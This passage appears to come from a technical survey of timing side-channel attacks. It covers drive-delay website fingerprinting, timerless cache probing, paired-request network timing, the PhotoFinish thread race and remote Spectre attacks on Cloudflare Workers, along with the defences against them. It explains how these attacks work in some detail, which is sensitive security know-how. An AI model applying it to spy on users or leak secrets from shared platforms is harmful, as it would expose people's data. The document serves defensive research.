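They tested this on a Mac mini with an M2 processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and a 256-gigabyte drive. The attacking page ran in Chrome while an automated program opened websites in Safari. They recorded 100 ten-second traces for each of 50 popular websites and kept a fifth of them for testing. The F1 score, which combines how many identifications were correct with how many visits the network recognised, was 88.95 percent for websites. It fell to 86.95 percent when they added visits to 300 other sites that the network had to classify as unknown. For ten applications that come with macOS, the score was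 95.83 percent. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time for the websites and 10 percent for the applications.

The researchers obtained these scores under favourable conditions. They trained and tested the network on the same computer, and each trace contained one event that began at a fixed time. They also restored the state of the operating system's file cache between application tests. On a computer in normal use, a recently closed application may start partly from memory and cause fewer reads from the drive. The experiment shows that the delays carry enough information to identify an activity, but not how well a network trained on one computer would recognise activity on someone else's.

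Tom's Hardware's *Researchers say they can spy on your browsing by measuring SSD activity* describes the file's size as the biggest obstacle, since most people would notice losing tens or hundreds of gigabytes of drive space. A little over 8 gigabytes would be enough on the test Mac, but a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory needs a file larger than 32 gigabytes. Chrome and Safari let a website use up to 60 percent of the drive. Firefox allows 10 percent or 10 gigabytes, whichever is less, although an attacker could spread the data over several websites. The victim's activity must also use the same drive as the browser. On Linux, the researchers confirmed that they could measure the delays but did not try to identify websites, and they did not test Windows.

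Weissteiner and colleagues suggest limiting these files to a size that fits in memory, such as 1 gigabyte, and watching for websites that together exceed that limit. Browsers could also withhold the fine clock from pages that use the file system. That would make each timing less precise, but a ten-second trace contains thousands of timings, and a busy drive slows many reads in a row. The researchers consider asking users for permission the most effective measure, but it would disrupt legitimate web applications, and many users would probably agree without thinking.

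Google's Chromium team replied that it does not consider fingerprinting a security vulnerability. Apple considered the attack out of scope for now but said it might add a defence later. Mozilla acknowledged the findings but had not yet changed Firefox.

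## Comparing two delays without a clock, 2017 to 2026

Amplification still requires a clock reading, even if the clock ticks only once a second. Most cache attacks discard nearly all the information in that reading. Flush+Reload, for example, compares a load's duration with a threshold and keeps one bit, which records a hit or a miss. Timerless probing gets that bit without a clock by finding out which of two events finished first, and it produces an ordinary value that the program can print. Xiao and Ainsworth's race inside one processor core also compares two delays, but it leaves the result in the cache, so the script needs amplification and a coarse clock to read it.

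### Instructions that report a cache event

The first methods relied on unusual processor features. One is transactional memory, which Intel sold as TSX. A program marks a stretch of code as a transaction, and the processor runs it provisionally. If another core interferes with the same data, the processor *aborts* the transaction by undoing its changes and jumping to a routine that the program has supplied. The processor tracks the transaction's data in its caches, so it also has to abort when it loses that data from the cache. According to *CACHE SNIPER* (2020), this happens when a line that the transaction has written leaves the first-level cache or a line that it has read leaves the third-level cache.

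*Prime+Abort* (Disselkoen, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack based on the second rule. The attacker starts a transaction, fills one set of the last-level cache by reading its own data, and waits. If the victim loads something into the same set, the cache evicts one of the attacker's lines and the transaction aborts. The abort replaces the timed second pass of Prime+Probe. On Intel's Skylake processors, the attack could detect up to three times as many events per second as Prime+Probe, with fewer false positives.

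*(M)WAIT for It* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later measured how long each method misses events between observations. Prime+Probe missed them for about 4,700 cycles in each round, because it has to read the whole set again, while a method based on TSX missed them for 108. Which method raised fewer false alarms depended on the load. On a quiet machine, the TSX method raised 1,609 a second and Prime+Probe raised 736. Under heavy load, the TSX method raised about 63,000 and Prime+Probe about 174,000. The TSX method raises false alarms because an interrupt or an unrelated program can also trigger an abort, and the abort doesn't reveal its cause.

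Intel has since disabled TSX on many processors through updates, and Zhang and colleagues considered Prime+Abort obsolete on modern processors. That may be too sweeping, because *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes TSX-Probe, a method that works against Intel's encrypted virtual machines.

Zhang and colleagues used two newer Intel instructions that save power while a program waits. Umonitor selects a cache line, and umwait puts the core into a light sleep until something writes to that line or a deadline passes. Linux sets the deadline at 100,000 cycles. Afterwards, a status bit that any program can read is 0 if the core woke early and 1 if it slept until the deadline.

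To tell a hit from a miss, one thread goes to sleep in this way. A second thread starts at the same moment, does a fixed amount of extra work, loads the address being tested and then writes to the monitored line. Suppose the extra work takes 99,850 cycles, a hit takes 50 and a miss takes 250. The write then comes at 99,900 cycles after a hit, in time to wake the sleeping thread, and at 100,100 cycles after a miss, which is too late. The attacker finds the right amount of extra work by trying it on known hits and misses. This is edge thresholding again, with the deadline in place of a clock tick. Intercepting rdtsc doesn't prevent this, because the processor keeps the time and the program never reads it.

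The same instructions make Spectre simpler. A sleeping core also wakes for a write that the processor carries out by mistake and then discards. The attacker looks for code in the victim that, after a wrong prediction, writes to one of two cache lines depending on a secret bit, and monitors the line that is written when the bit is 1. On an ordinary Linux installation, this attack leaked about 56 kilobits a second after allowing for errors, about seven times the rate of the leaky.page demonstration. But it ran as a native program, and the researchers had added the vulnerable code to the victim, as is usual in such experiments.

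These instructions work inside virtual machines under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, so they matter to cloud providers. JavaScript and WebAssembly can't issue them. AMD's equivalent doesn't report why the core woke up, and KVM turns it into an instruction that does nothing. Researchers have found other timerless methods for Apple's M1 and for ARM and RISC-V processors, and Invalidate+Compare works without a timer on graphics processors. Each method depends on a particular design, so a manufacturer or a hypervisor can sometimes switch off the feature it needs.

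### Which response came back first

Comparing the order of two events also works over a network, where it removes a much larger source of error. A server's reply takes longer if the server has more to compute, and the extra time can reveal a secret. But the network also delays the request and the reply by random amounts, which are often thousands of times larger than that extra time.

Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, in *Timeless Timing Attacks* (2020), put two requests into a single network packet. One asks for a task of known length and the other for a task whose length depends on the secret. Both requests reach the server together, whatever happened to the packet on the way. The server works on them in parallel and numbers its outgoing data in order, so delays on the way back can't change which response was first. If *x* is the first request in the packet and *y* the second, the response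 to *x* comes later exactly when

*t*_x − *t*_y > (*J*_y − *J*_x) + *d*.

Here *t* is the average processing time of each request, *J* is the random variation in that time on the server, and *d* is the head start that *x* gets while the server is still decrypting *y*, including its own variation. The formula has no term for the network.

The head start initially spoiled the method, because two identical requests almost always came back in the order they were sent. The researchers cancelled it by adding 40 meaningless parameters to the web address in the first request. The server took about as long to read these as to decrypt the second request.

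They tested the method on nine Amazon servers in Europe, the United States and South-East Asia, sending the requests from Belgium. The table shows how many attempts they needed for 95 percent accuracy. A dash means 100,000 attempts were not enough.

| Difference in processing time | Pairs of requests, comparing order over the internet | Single requests, ordinary timing within Europe | Single requests, ordinary timing on the server itself |
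|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ns | 39,342 | – | – |
| 200 ns | 9,917 | – | 17,533 |
| 1 µs | 466 | – | 856 |
| 10 µs | 11 | 23,220 | 20 |
| 50 µs | 6 | 333 | 14 |

Comparing the order of responses from another continent thus worked about as well as measuring the delays on the server itself. Over Tor, where round-trip times varied by about 32 ms, 96 pairs were still enough to detect a difference of 10 µs. However, the test servers only waited for a set time, and real websites vary more. With Apache, a more complex web server, the smallest difference the researchers could detect was 500 ns.

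A web page can use the method on a visitor's behalf. It can't read another site's responses, but it learns when each one begins to arrive, and so which came first. It also can't control the packets directly, but it can get two requests into the same packet by sending a large dummy upload first. The upload uses up all the data the browser may send before the server confirms receipt, so the two requests have to wait, and the browser then sends them together.

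Van Goethem and colleagues found a suitable target at HackerOne, a company that collects reports of security flaws. Searches of its private reports took longer if they found something. If a client's employee opened a malicious page, the page could use the employee's login to search for a word, and fewer than 20 pairs of requests were enough to show whether any report contained it. Researchers reported the timing difference to HackerOne eight times in all, but only this team earned a reward, because it was the first to show a feasible attack. HackerOne then changed the search so that other websites could no longer start it.

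On the ordinary web, the attack needs a server that handles several requests from one connection in parallel, as the HTTP/2 protocol allows. Through Tor, it also worked with the older HTTP/1.1, because requests from two separate connections can end up in the same packet on the last stretch to the server. In both cases, the attack measures only the server's work, so a script must run the race on the visitor's own computer to detect a cache miss there.

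### Two threads and one shared word

Hornetz and colleagues turned the two-thread race that Purnal and colleagues had proposed into PhotoFinish, which needs no special instructions. It uses a *probing thread*, which loads the address in question, and a *reference thread*, which loads something that is certainly in its first-level cache. The race has four steps:

1. The reference thread waits in a tight loop and watches a word in shared memory.
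2. The probing thread changes this word as a starting signal and immediately begins its load.
3. The reference thread notices the signal a little later and begins its own load.
4. As soon as its load is complete, each thread writes to a second shared word. The probing thread writes 0 and the reference thread writes 1.

The later write replaces the earlier one. If the word holds 1 after both writes, the reference thread wrote last, so the probing thread's load was fast. If it holds 0, the load was slow.

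The delay before the reference thread notices the signal is the *synchronisation delay*. Processors keep their caches consistent by passing the right to write a line from core to core, and that takes time. The reference thread therefore finishes after the synchronisation delay plus the length of its own load. This moment has to fall between the two outcomes:

fast < synchronisation + reference < slow.

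If the reference load takes as long as a fast probing load, the left side always holds, and the condition becomes

slow − fast > synchronisation.

If a hit takes 5 cycles, a miss takes 250 and the synchronisation delay is 100, the gap of 245 cycles is large enough to tell the two apart. Loads that take 5 and 50 cycles are too close, because both finish before the reference thread does. The attacker can then add a fixed delay, or *padding*, to the probing thread between its load and its write. With 70 cycles of padding, the probing thread finishes before the reference thread after the faster load and after it following the slower one.

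| Loads to tell apart | Padding | Fast case finishes at | Slow case finishes at | Reference finishes at | Final value, fast and slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 250 cycles | none | 5 | 250 | 105 | 1 and 0 |
| 5 and 50 cycles | none | 5 | 50 | 105 | 1 and 1 |
| 5 and 50 cycles | 70 | 75 | 120 | 105 | 1 and 0 |

Any padding between 55 and 100 cycles would work. This range is always as wide as the gap between the two loads, so on a machine without jitter, any gap, however small, would have a padding that works. The padding is a chain of additions, each of which depends on the result of the one before. To find the right length, the attacker runs races with known hits and known misses. The chain is too short if the probing thread finishes first in both cases, and too long if it finishes last in both.

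The unpadded race doesn't need this step because the reference load supplies the comparison. An ordinary timing attack has to find out how many cycles separate hits from misses on the machine it runs on.

Hornetz and colleagues take two steps to keep the race fair. They use the loaded value in the write, because a modern core may otherwise carry out the write before the earlier load has finished. They also give both cores an equal copy of the contested word before each race, because a core that already had permission to write to it would win too often.

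### Results on 38 processors

The researchers tested PhotoFinish on 38 processors spanning four instruction sets. Seven of the processors have two kinds of core, which makes 45 configurations. The two threads ran on separate cores. The table shows the number of configurations in which a single race could distinguish two kinds of access.

| Accesses to tell apart | Without padding | With padding |
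|---|---|---|
| First-level cache or main memory | 41 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Last-level cache or main memory | 37 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| First-level or third-level cache | – | 32 of 45 |
| First-level or second-level cache | – | 15 of 45 |

Success is measured by the F1 score, with thresholds of 0.97 and 0.99 for the two results without padding and 0.98 for those with it. A test that always answered "hit" would score 0.67. Flush+Reload needs the distinction in the first row, and Prime+Probe on the last-level cache needs the one in the second.

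The condition explains two of the four failures without padding. On an Intel Core i5-6400T, main memory is about 88 cycles slower than the first-level cache, which is less than the synchronisation delay of 95 cycles. In the other two failures, main memory access times varied so much that some cache misses finished before the reference.

The synchronisation delay also depends on which cores run the threads. On one AMD server processor, it was 78 cycles between neighbouring cores and averaged 563 between cores in different groups. An attacker whose threads end up in different groups, or move between them, would have to find new padding or repeat the race.

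The tests on real code show better what an attacker could do. One target was an old AES implementation in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that looks up table values at positions that depend on the key. The unpadded race recovered part of the first key byte in all 1,000 attempts on 37 of 41 configurations, typically in about a third of a second. On the Core i5-6400T, it failed every time without padding but succeeded every time with 75 cycles of padding. Researchers often use this AES code as a benchmark because it is easy to attack. The attacker chose the data to encrypt and repeated the encryption thousands of times, and the attacking and encrypting programs shared the memory that held the tables.

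On Apple's M1, the researchers used PhotoFinish to find eviction sets and then to receive data through the cache. They found a minimal set in 163 of 200 runs, in a median time of 289 ms. At 30 kilobytes a second, the receiver got a median of 96.87 percent of the bits right. Both sides used the processor's 24 MHz counter to agree on when each bit began, so the channel was not entirely clock-free. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that another cache line could signal the start of each bit instead.

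A single race has only two outcomes, so it cannot distinguish among more than two possibilities. The last-level cache of one Intel processor has 12 parts at slightly different distances from each core. To find out which part held an address, the researchers had to run 512 races at each of many padding lengths, and they identified the right part 96.9 percent of the time. A precise clock could in principle identify it with one reading.

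### What the browser test covers

Hornetz and colleagues also wrote both threads in WebAssembly and ran them in Chromium 147, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. The race used only web workers and SharedArrayBuffer. They tested 50 combinations of x86 processor, core type and thread position. Without padding, 46 scored at least 0.99 in distinguishing first-level cache hits from main-memory reads, and with padding all 50 succeeded. The average synchronisation delay was 129 cycles, up from 99 in native code. The Core i5-6400T, on which the unpadded native race had failed, scored 0.97 in the browser, possibly because the browser's slower code delayed the probing thread as padding would.

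The researchers patched Chromium to put the data in the right place before each race. To measure accuracy, they had to know whether the data was in the cache, and a web page has no instruction that removes it. The patch played no part in the race itself, so the experiment shows that a page can read the state of the cache. A real attack would also have to evict the data, which takes an eviction set, and wait for a victim. The M1 experiment suggests that PhotoFinish could help find the eviction set, but that experiment used native code. The browser test also controlled which cores the threads ran on, which a web page can't do.

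### Counting threads and the value of blocking clocks

Like a counting thread, PhotoFinish needs parallel threads and shared memory. Its advantage is that it waits for only one signal to pass between cores, whereas a counting thread depends on a steady stream of them. The counting loop takes less than seven cycles per step on every processor tested, but not every step is visible to another core. On the AMD server processor, the visible count changed only every 205 cycles on average, while the synchronisation delay was 78 cycles. At 3 GHz, 205 cycles are nearly 70 ns, far more than the 2 ns that Schwarz and colleagues reported for their counting thread in 2017. The interval between visible changes was clearly longer than the synchronisation delay in 28 of the 45 configurations and clearly shorter in 5.

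This made surprisingly little difference to the results. The researchers ran both methods on the same processors. They separately tested two threads running on one core, which many processors allow.

| Threads | Accesses to tell apart | Counting thread | PhotoFinish without padding | PhotoFinish with padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On separate cores | First-level cache or main memory | 36 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
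| On separate cores | Last-level cache or main memory | 32 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| On one core | First-level cache or main memory | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| On one core | Last-level cache or main memory | 16 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

On separate cores, PhotoFinish was slightly better than the counting thread. On one core, the counting thread was much better at the harder task, because the two racing threads compete for the core's circuits and their timing becomes less regular. A counting thread can also measure how long something took, which a race can't do. So PhotoFinish gives an attacker little that a counting thread would not.

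This matters for sandboxes because a platform can't solve the problem by stopping programs from counting. Even if a browser could find and disturb every counting thread, a program with shared memory could still compare two delays without a clock, using one write from each thread. Making the official timer coarser doesn't affect this race. Withholding SharedArrayBuffer, as browsers do on ordinary pages, blocks this version of PhotoFinish, but attackers can regain access to it on their own websites by turning on cross-origin isolation.

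Hornetz and colleagues discuss restricting shared memory or parallel execution instead. A platform could make threads exchange messages and add a random delay to each one. An attacker could still run a race using messages, but a single result would be worthless. Repeating the race and averaging the results would still work, so the amount leaked would again depend on how many times the attacker can get the victim to repeat its work. Another option is to let only one thread at a time write to a piece of shared memory. That prevents two threads from racing to write to the same word, but a counting thread would keep running because it is the only writer to its memory.

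The strictest option is to make a program's threads take turns instead of running at the same time, as JavaScript's asynchronous functions already do. This stops both PhotoFinish and counting threads, but it limits the program to one core. It would not stop the races inside a single core.

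## Clocks reached over the network: the Cloudflare Workers case, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can time the work of a web page even if the page contains no scripts. Shusterman, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) did this with only HTML and CSS in *Prime+Probe 1, JavaScript 0*. Their page makes the browser search a long string, which takes longer if another program has pushed the string out of the cache. The page then requests something from an address that only the attacker's server can look up. The server measures the time between two such look-ups, which corresponds to how long the search took (The Hacker News, 2021).

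Suppose that a program sends one message at time *s*₁ and another at *s*₂, and that the messages take *n*₁ and *n*₂ to arrive. The receiver then measures

(*s*₂ + *n*₂) − (*s*₁ + *n*₁) = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

The first bracket on the right is the time the program spent between the messages. The second is the difference between the two network delays, so a constant delay of any length cancels out. Any program that can choose when to send two messages therefore has a remote timer, and a sandbox can't prevent this by changing its own clocks.

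Shusterman and colleagues took away one browser feature after another and looked for an attack that still worked.

| What the browser withholds | What supplies the time | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| Fine timers | passes over a large block of memory between two coarse ticks | none |
| All timers and threads | errors from failed address look-ups | any look-up server |
| Timers, threads and arrays | messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions | attacker's server |
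| All JavaScript | address look-ups caused by CSS | attacker's look-up server |

The errors work as a clock because browsers handle them predictably. If a page requests an image from a nonexistent domain, the browser waits exactly one network round trip before reporting the failure.

The researchers used these methods to identify which of 100 popular websites a visitor had opened. They recorded 100 visits to each site, for 30 seconds each, and trained a neural network on the traces. The JavaScript versions were right more than 90 percent of the time on Intel, AMD, Samsung and Apple processors, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. The CSS version was less accurate. The measurements show only how busy the cache is, but this is enough to recognise a website. Each measurement lasts milliseconds, so small variations in the network have little effect.

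Reading a computer's memory over a network is much harder, because a single cache miss adds so little delay. In 2018, an attack called NetSpectre did it without running any code on the victim's machine, although the victim's own software had to contain a suitable weakness. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues, 2021) reports that telling cached from uncached data this way takes about a million measurements on a local network, and lists NetSpectre's speed as 7.5 bytes an hour. Cloud companies sell the ability to run code on their machines, and an attacker who has it can lengthen the delay and then measure it.

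### A clock that stops while code runs

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' scripts on servers around the world, close to the people who use them. *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020), by the service's architect, Kenton Varda, explains why the company put many customers' scripts in one operating-system process. Every script had to be available in all of the roughly 200 locations Cloudflare then had, some with only a few machines. Each machine therefore had to hold thousands of scripts, with a couple of megabytes of memory for each, and a single core might switch between thousands of them in a second. Cloudflare found that giving each script its own process could easily take ten times as much processor time.

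Workers instead relies on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to keep the scripts apart. Each script has its own heap, the memory that holds its objects, and V8's checks stop it from reading another script's heap. Spectre bypasses such checks, so browsers moved to separate processes. Cloudflare tried to make Spectre leak data too slowly to be useful.

Cloudflare Workers accepts only JavaScript and WebAssembly, so customers can't use rdtsc or the instruction that flushes a cache line. Its clock also stands still while a script computes, so a script that reads the time before and after a million steps gets the same value twice. According to Cloudflare's current *Security model* documentation, the clock shows the time of the script's last input or output. Cloudflare introduced this restriction in mid-2017, before Spectre became public, because it was worried about timing leaks in general.

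Workers has no threads or shared memory either, so a script cannot measure time with a second thread that increments a counter, or by racing two threads. Even if two scripts handle the same request, they run one after the other. According to the documentation, browsers could not add such rules later because existing web pages depend on the features that Workers never offered.

Mcilroy and colleagues' argument against coarse clocks assumes that the clock stays close to real time, but the Workers clock falls further behind for as long as the script computes. It catches up once the script communicates, and a clock outside the platform keeps running while the script computes.

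Cloudflare acknowledged in 2020 that the person who sends a request to a script can measure how long the response takes, and can average many measurements to remove the network's noise. The company had tried, with help from Spectre experts, to build an attack using such measurements, but none of its attempts had worked in production. It expected any successful attack to take at least hours, and perhaps weeks.

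Cloudflare planned to use that time for what it called "cascading slow-downs". If a script behaves suspiciously for even a second, the platform can move it into a separate process. Restarting the whole system once a day changes the memory layout, so an attacker has to search for the secret again. The platform can also move scripts between machines.

Cloudflare compared this with encryption, which an attacker can always break in principle by trying every key. The comparison is generous to Cloudflare, because its estimate depended on the best attack its testers had managed to build, while the number of guesses needed to break encryption is determined by the length of the key. Gray had raised the same objection to the 10 bits a second that Digital measured under fuzzy time.

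### Two bits a minute

The 2021 study gave a first estimate of the attack's speed. Martin Schwarzl and others at Graz University of Technology carried it out with researchers elsewhere, including Varda. Their script sends a message to a timing server, uses Spectre to read one bit of the victim's memory, and sends a second message. It repeats the read hundreds of thousands of times to make the timing difference between a 0 and a 1 large enough to measure. In the study, that difference was about 22 million processor cycles, or roughly 10 ms.

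One run took about 30 seconds and revealed one bit, which gives about 120 bits an hour. At that speed, revealing a 32-byte login token would take a little over two hours.

This was an estimate of the best possible attack. The researchers used a private copy of the Workers software, with the timing server on the same machine. They assumed that the attacker knew where the secret was and that every Spectre read succeeded, although only 54 percent did in their tests. With the default settings, which let a script run for 50 ms, the attack did not work. But they warned that slow demonstrations of this kind often need only more engineering to become practical.

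Their defence, *Dynamic Process Isolation*, looks for scripts that behave like a Spectre attack and moves only those into separate processes. Processors have counters for events such as branches and cache misses. A Spectre attack repeatedly runs a small piece of code with many branches, so the detector divides the number of branches by a measure of how much code the script uses. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the platform isolates the script but lets it continue. A false alarm therefore slows a customer's script down without breaking it.

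The choice of threshold mattered because isolating a typical small script increased its processor time eightfold and its memory use two to five times. A strict threshold would have flagged 21 percent of ordinary scripts, while the one the researchers chose flagged 0.61 percent. If all scripts otherwise used the same amount of processor time, isolating 0.61 percent of them would add about 4 percent to the total. Reading the counters added another 2 percent. The researchers read them directly because the standard Linux interface would have added 22 percent.

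The detector recognised the researchers' own attack and every sample attack they tried, although one type of Spectre needed an additional counter. The researchers could evade detection by slowing their attack down, but it then leaked only about one bit an hour. The later conference version, *Robust and Scalable Process Isolation against Spectre in the Cloud*, concludes that the method fully mitigates Spectre attacks between customers. That claim was too strong because it assumed that attackers would not find a much faster way to enlarge the delay, and Röttger and Janc had already published one in 2021.

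### Five clocks outside the sandbox

Schwarzl later joined Cloudflare and returned to the question with a colleague there and three researchers from the University of Edinburgh, including Xiao and Ainsworth, who had built the *Hacky Racers* attack. This time they tested the live service. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* in August of that year. They did the work in 2024 and early 2025, according to Cloudflare's own account, *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen.

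The researchers compared five remote timers that the attacking script reached over a WebSocket. Two were other Workers scripts that returned the platform's ordinary time, which advances in steps of 1 ms. One of these ran in the same process as the attacking script. A third script served as a comparison, because it could read a precise internal clock that only Cloudflare's staff can enable. The fourth timer was a rented Amazon server in Stockholm, about 1,200 km from the data centre. The fifth ran on the same machine as the attacking script, in a *container*, an isolated environment for native programs that Cloudflare also sells. The Amazon server and the container both read the time with rdtsc.

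The script created delays of known length, and each timer measured every delay 5,000 times. The table gives the median reading, with the standard deviation in brackets as a measure of the noise. All values are in milliseconds.

| Remote timer | Delay of 0.1 | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another script, ordinary clock | 0 (0.449) | 1.000 (0.334) | 2.000 (0.743) |
| Script in the same process, ordinary clock | 0 (0.300) | 1.000 (0.481) | 2.000 (0.472) |
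| Script with the internal clock | 0.162 (0.064) | 1.096 (0.262) | 2.101 (0.518) |
| Server 1,200 km away | 0.132 (0.168) | 1.091 (0.446) | 2.122 (0.675) |
| Container on the same machine | 0.116 (0.133) | 1.100 (0.259) | 2.125 (0.319) |

Distance made surprisingly little difference. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 6 ms to travel 1,200 km, 60 times the shortest delay in the table, but both messages make the same journey, so the travel time largely cancels out. A nearby timer doesn't help if its clock is coarse. The server in Stockholm could resolve 0.1 ms, at least on average, but the script in the same process could not.

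None of the timers could measure a single cache miss. For very short delays, the container's noise was about 0.16 ms, or 160,000 ns, and a hit and a miss differ by 80 ns. Averaging *N* measurements divides the noise by √*N*. If the difference Δ has to cover two standard deviations on each side, as in the calculation for the 100 µs clock, then

*N* = (4σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the noise of one measurement. This gives 64 million measurements for a single bit, so the researchers had to enlarge the difference first.

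### Why nested repetition beat the noise

Each of the two known ways to enlarge a small timing difference had a drawback. The leaky.page loop, which exploits the cache's replacement rule, could enlarge one trace to a difference of about 0.4 ms before an interrupt destroyed the cache state, but noise on a busy production machine could reach a few milliseconds. Plain repetition has no such limit, but it is slow.

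The researchers put the loop inside a second loop. Each round prepares the cache, reads the secret bit and enlarges the result for a short time, and then the next round starts afresh. The script sends one message before the first round and another after the last. If *R* is the number of rounds, *d* the difference that an undisturbed round produces, and *p* the proportion of rounds that interrupts spoil completely, the total difference is

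*R* (1 − *p*) *d*.

If the timings for a 0 and a 1 differ by 20 µs in each unspoiled round, and one round in ten is spoiled, the total difference over 100 rounds is 1.8 ms. A spoiled round takes about as long for a 0 as for a 1, so it adds nothing to the difference but doesn't bias the result toward the wrong answer.

More rounds increase the difference but not the network noise, which affects only the first and last messages. A longer measurement can therefore make the difference larger than the noise. The platform stops scripts that compute for too long without a pause, but its limit leaves enough time for such a measurement.

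If the difference is 1 ms, the formula requires 4 measurements when the noise is 0.5 ms and 36 when it is 1.5 ms. The researchers found that 5 to 40 were enough. They first had the script read bits with known values to measure how long a 0 and a 1 took on that machine at that moment. In 253 tests over 28 hours, the median difference was 1.17 ms. It shrank when other customers kept the machine busy but never disappeared.

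### 12 bits a second in production

The complete attack read a secret from another script on the live service at up to 12 bits a second, with 99.16 percent of the bits correct. That is 360 times the speed estimated in 2021. At 12 bits a second, reading a 32-byte token takes about 21 seconds instead of two hours, with two wrong bits on average. Dynamic Process Isolation did not detect the attack. The researchers wrote the victim's script themselves and placed a login token in it, and they did not read any customer's data.

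An attacker could easily get into the victim's process, often a difficult step in a cloud attack, because Cloudflare designed Workers to run any script on any machine. Cloudflare's documentation says that customers on the free plan do not share a process with large corporate customers. However, Schwarzl and colleagues describe a single shared process on each machine, which would have let an attacker target more customers. The machines also use very similar processors, so an attack prepared for one should behave much the same on another.

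The researchers got their best result, 12 bits a second, under favourable conditions. They worked at night, when the machine used between 10 and 25 percent of its processor capacity, and kept both scripts on the same machine. They used the container as their timer. They argue that all five timers can measure the signal if it is enlarged enough, but they did not repeat the full attack with the server in Stockholm.

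The accuracy figure comes from a preliminary test in which the script read 128 bytes of harmless system data, whose address Cloudflare had supplied through a debugging function. To read the token, the script had to find the victim's memory itself, but according to the paper, the speed and accuracy were similar. At busy times, the preparatory steps failed more often and the attack slowed down. Even an attack ten times slower would read the token in under four minutes, whereas Cloudflare had planned for attacks taking hours or weeks.

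Cloudflare was involved in the study, so its staff could check the results with internal tools, and they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own product. But readers have only the company's word that nobody had exploited the weakness. Schwarzl and Pedersen report no sign of exploitation in the previous three years but do not describe how the company looked for it. In August 2026, Cloudflare's documentation still stated that the company had not been able to develop a remote timing attack that worked in production, more than a year after its own researchers had developed one.

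### Separating customers inside one process

Cloudflare had fixed the weakness before the study appeared. It kept the shared process but made it harder for one script to reach another's memory.

One change was to adopt the *V8 Sandbox*, a feature that Google developed to contain programming errors in V8. Some arrays in V8 used to store the full 64-bit address of their data. The attack, like the V8 engineers' universal read gadget, used a false address to read from anywhere in the process. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* how the new design replaces these addresses with distances from a fixed starting point. Distances to objects have 32 bits and can reach 4 gigabytes, while those to array data have 33 bits and can reach 8. Even if an attacker supplies a false distance, the resulting address lies within the script's own 8-gigabyte region.

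Workers could not use the feature at first because it limited the heap memory of a whole process to 4 gigabytes, far too little for thousands of scripts (Igalia, 2025). Cloudflare commissioned Igalia, a software company, to change V8 so that one process could contain many 4-gigabyte heap regions, and Cloudflare now gives each script its own region.

Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that their attack no longer worked with the V8 Sandbox. They do not consider the sandbox a complete defence against Spectre, because V8 has not yet converted all its objects and other forms of Spectre may not need a full address.

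The other main change, which Cloudflare deployed in September 2025, uses *memory protection keys*. This processor feature labels each page of memory with a key and lets a thread access only the pages whose keys it currently holds. Switching keys is much faster than switching processes. In 2021, Schwarzl and colleagues had dismissed the feature as impractical for Workers, because a processor offers only 16 keys and a process holds thousands of scripts.

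Cloudflare accepted that scripts would have to share keys. About 12 are available for scripts, because V8 needs a few for other purposes. If the platform assigns keys at random, a script that tries to read another script's heap has the wrong key in 11 cases out of 12 (92 percent), and the processor blocks the access. But in a process with 1,200 scripts, about 100 would have the same key as the attacker. The 92 percent figure in the 2026 study is a calculation, and the study does not report how often the keys stopped the attack in practice.

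Combining the keys with the V8 Sandbox gives better protection. Cloudflare packs the 8-gigabyte regions next to each other in memory and assigns the keys in strict rotation. With 12 keys, a key comes up again only after 11 other regions, which together cover 88 gigabytes. An attacker who corrupts an array's recorded size can make V8 use too large a position in it. Positions have 32 bits and each element takes up to 8 bytes, so the furthest that such an access can reach is

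2³² × 8 bytes = 32 gigabytes.

Every other script within that range has a different key, so the processor catches the access. Corry and Gupta claim full coverage only for this kind of attack. If a Spectre attack could again choose any address in the process, it could target a distant region with the same key. An attacker who could run native instructions could switch the keys off.

Cloudflare also improved Dynamic Process Isolation to handle scripts that run for a long time or exchange many messages. It is investigating whether the detector could recognise the use of a remote timer from repeated messages around long computations. A harmless script that reports its progress to a server might look similar, but the platform can isolate a script flagged by mistake.

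None of these changes removes the remote timer. Schwarzl and colleagues see no way to remove it while scripts can contact outside servers, and a Workers script that couldn't communicate would be useless to customers. The researchers also discuss LeakLess, a research system that keeps passwords and tokens outside the shared process and inserts them into a request only as it leaves. Developers have to mark each secret by hand, and the method doesn't help if the script has to work with the confidential data.

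## Taking time away from programs by design, 2010 to 2026

Cloudflare stops a script's clock while the script computes, yet a server 1,200 km away could still time it. To take time away completely, a platform has to control everything a program can observe, and also what people elsewhere can observe about the program. The general method is *deterministic execution*, in which a program's results depend only on its inputs. If *x* stands for the inputs, *d* for the delays that the hardware happens to add, and *O*(*x*, *d*) for everything the program can observe, the requirement is

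*O*(*x*, *d*) = *O*(*x*, *d*′) for all delays *d* and *d*′.

A cache hit and a cache miss differ only in the value of *d*, so the program observes the same thing in both cases. Amplification doesn't help an attacker, because it only lengthens the delay. A deterministic clock counts the program's own instructions and can fall behind real time by any amount, so Mcilroy and colleagues' argument that a leak always remains doesn't apply to it.

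A platform that replaces the clock must also remove other ways for a program to measure time. When two threads race to write to one shared word, the result reveals which was faster, so the platform has to settle the winner in advance. The order in which two messages arrive reveals the same thing, so the platform must deliver them in a fixed order. The outcome of a timeout such as "give up after one second" also depends on a delay, so the platform has to replace it with a limit on the number of instructions. People outside the machine can still time the program's output with their own clocks, but the platform can decide when the output leaves.

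### Cloud jobs as mathematical functions

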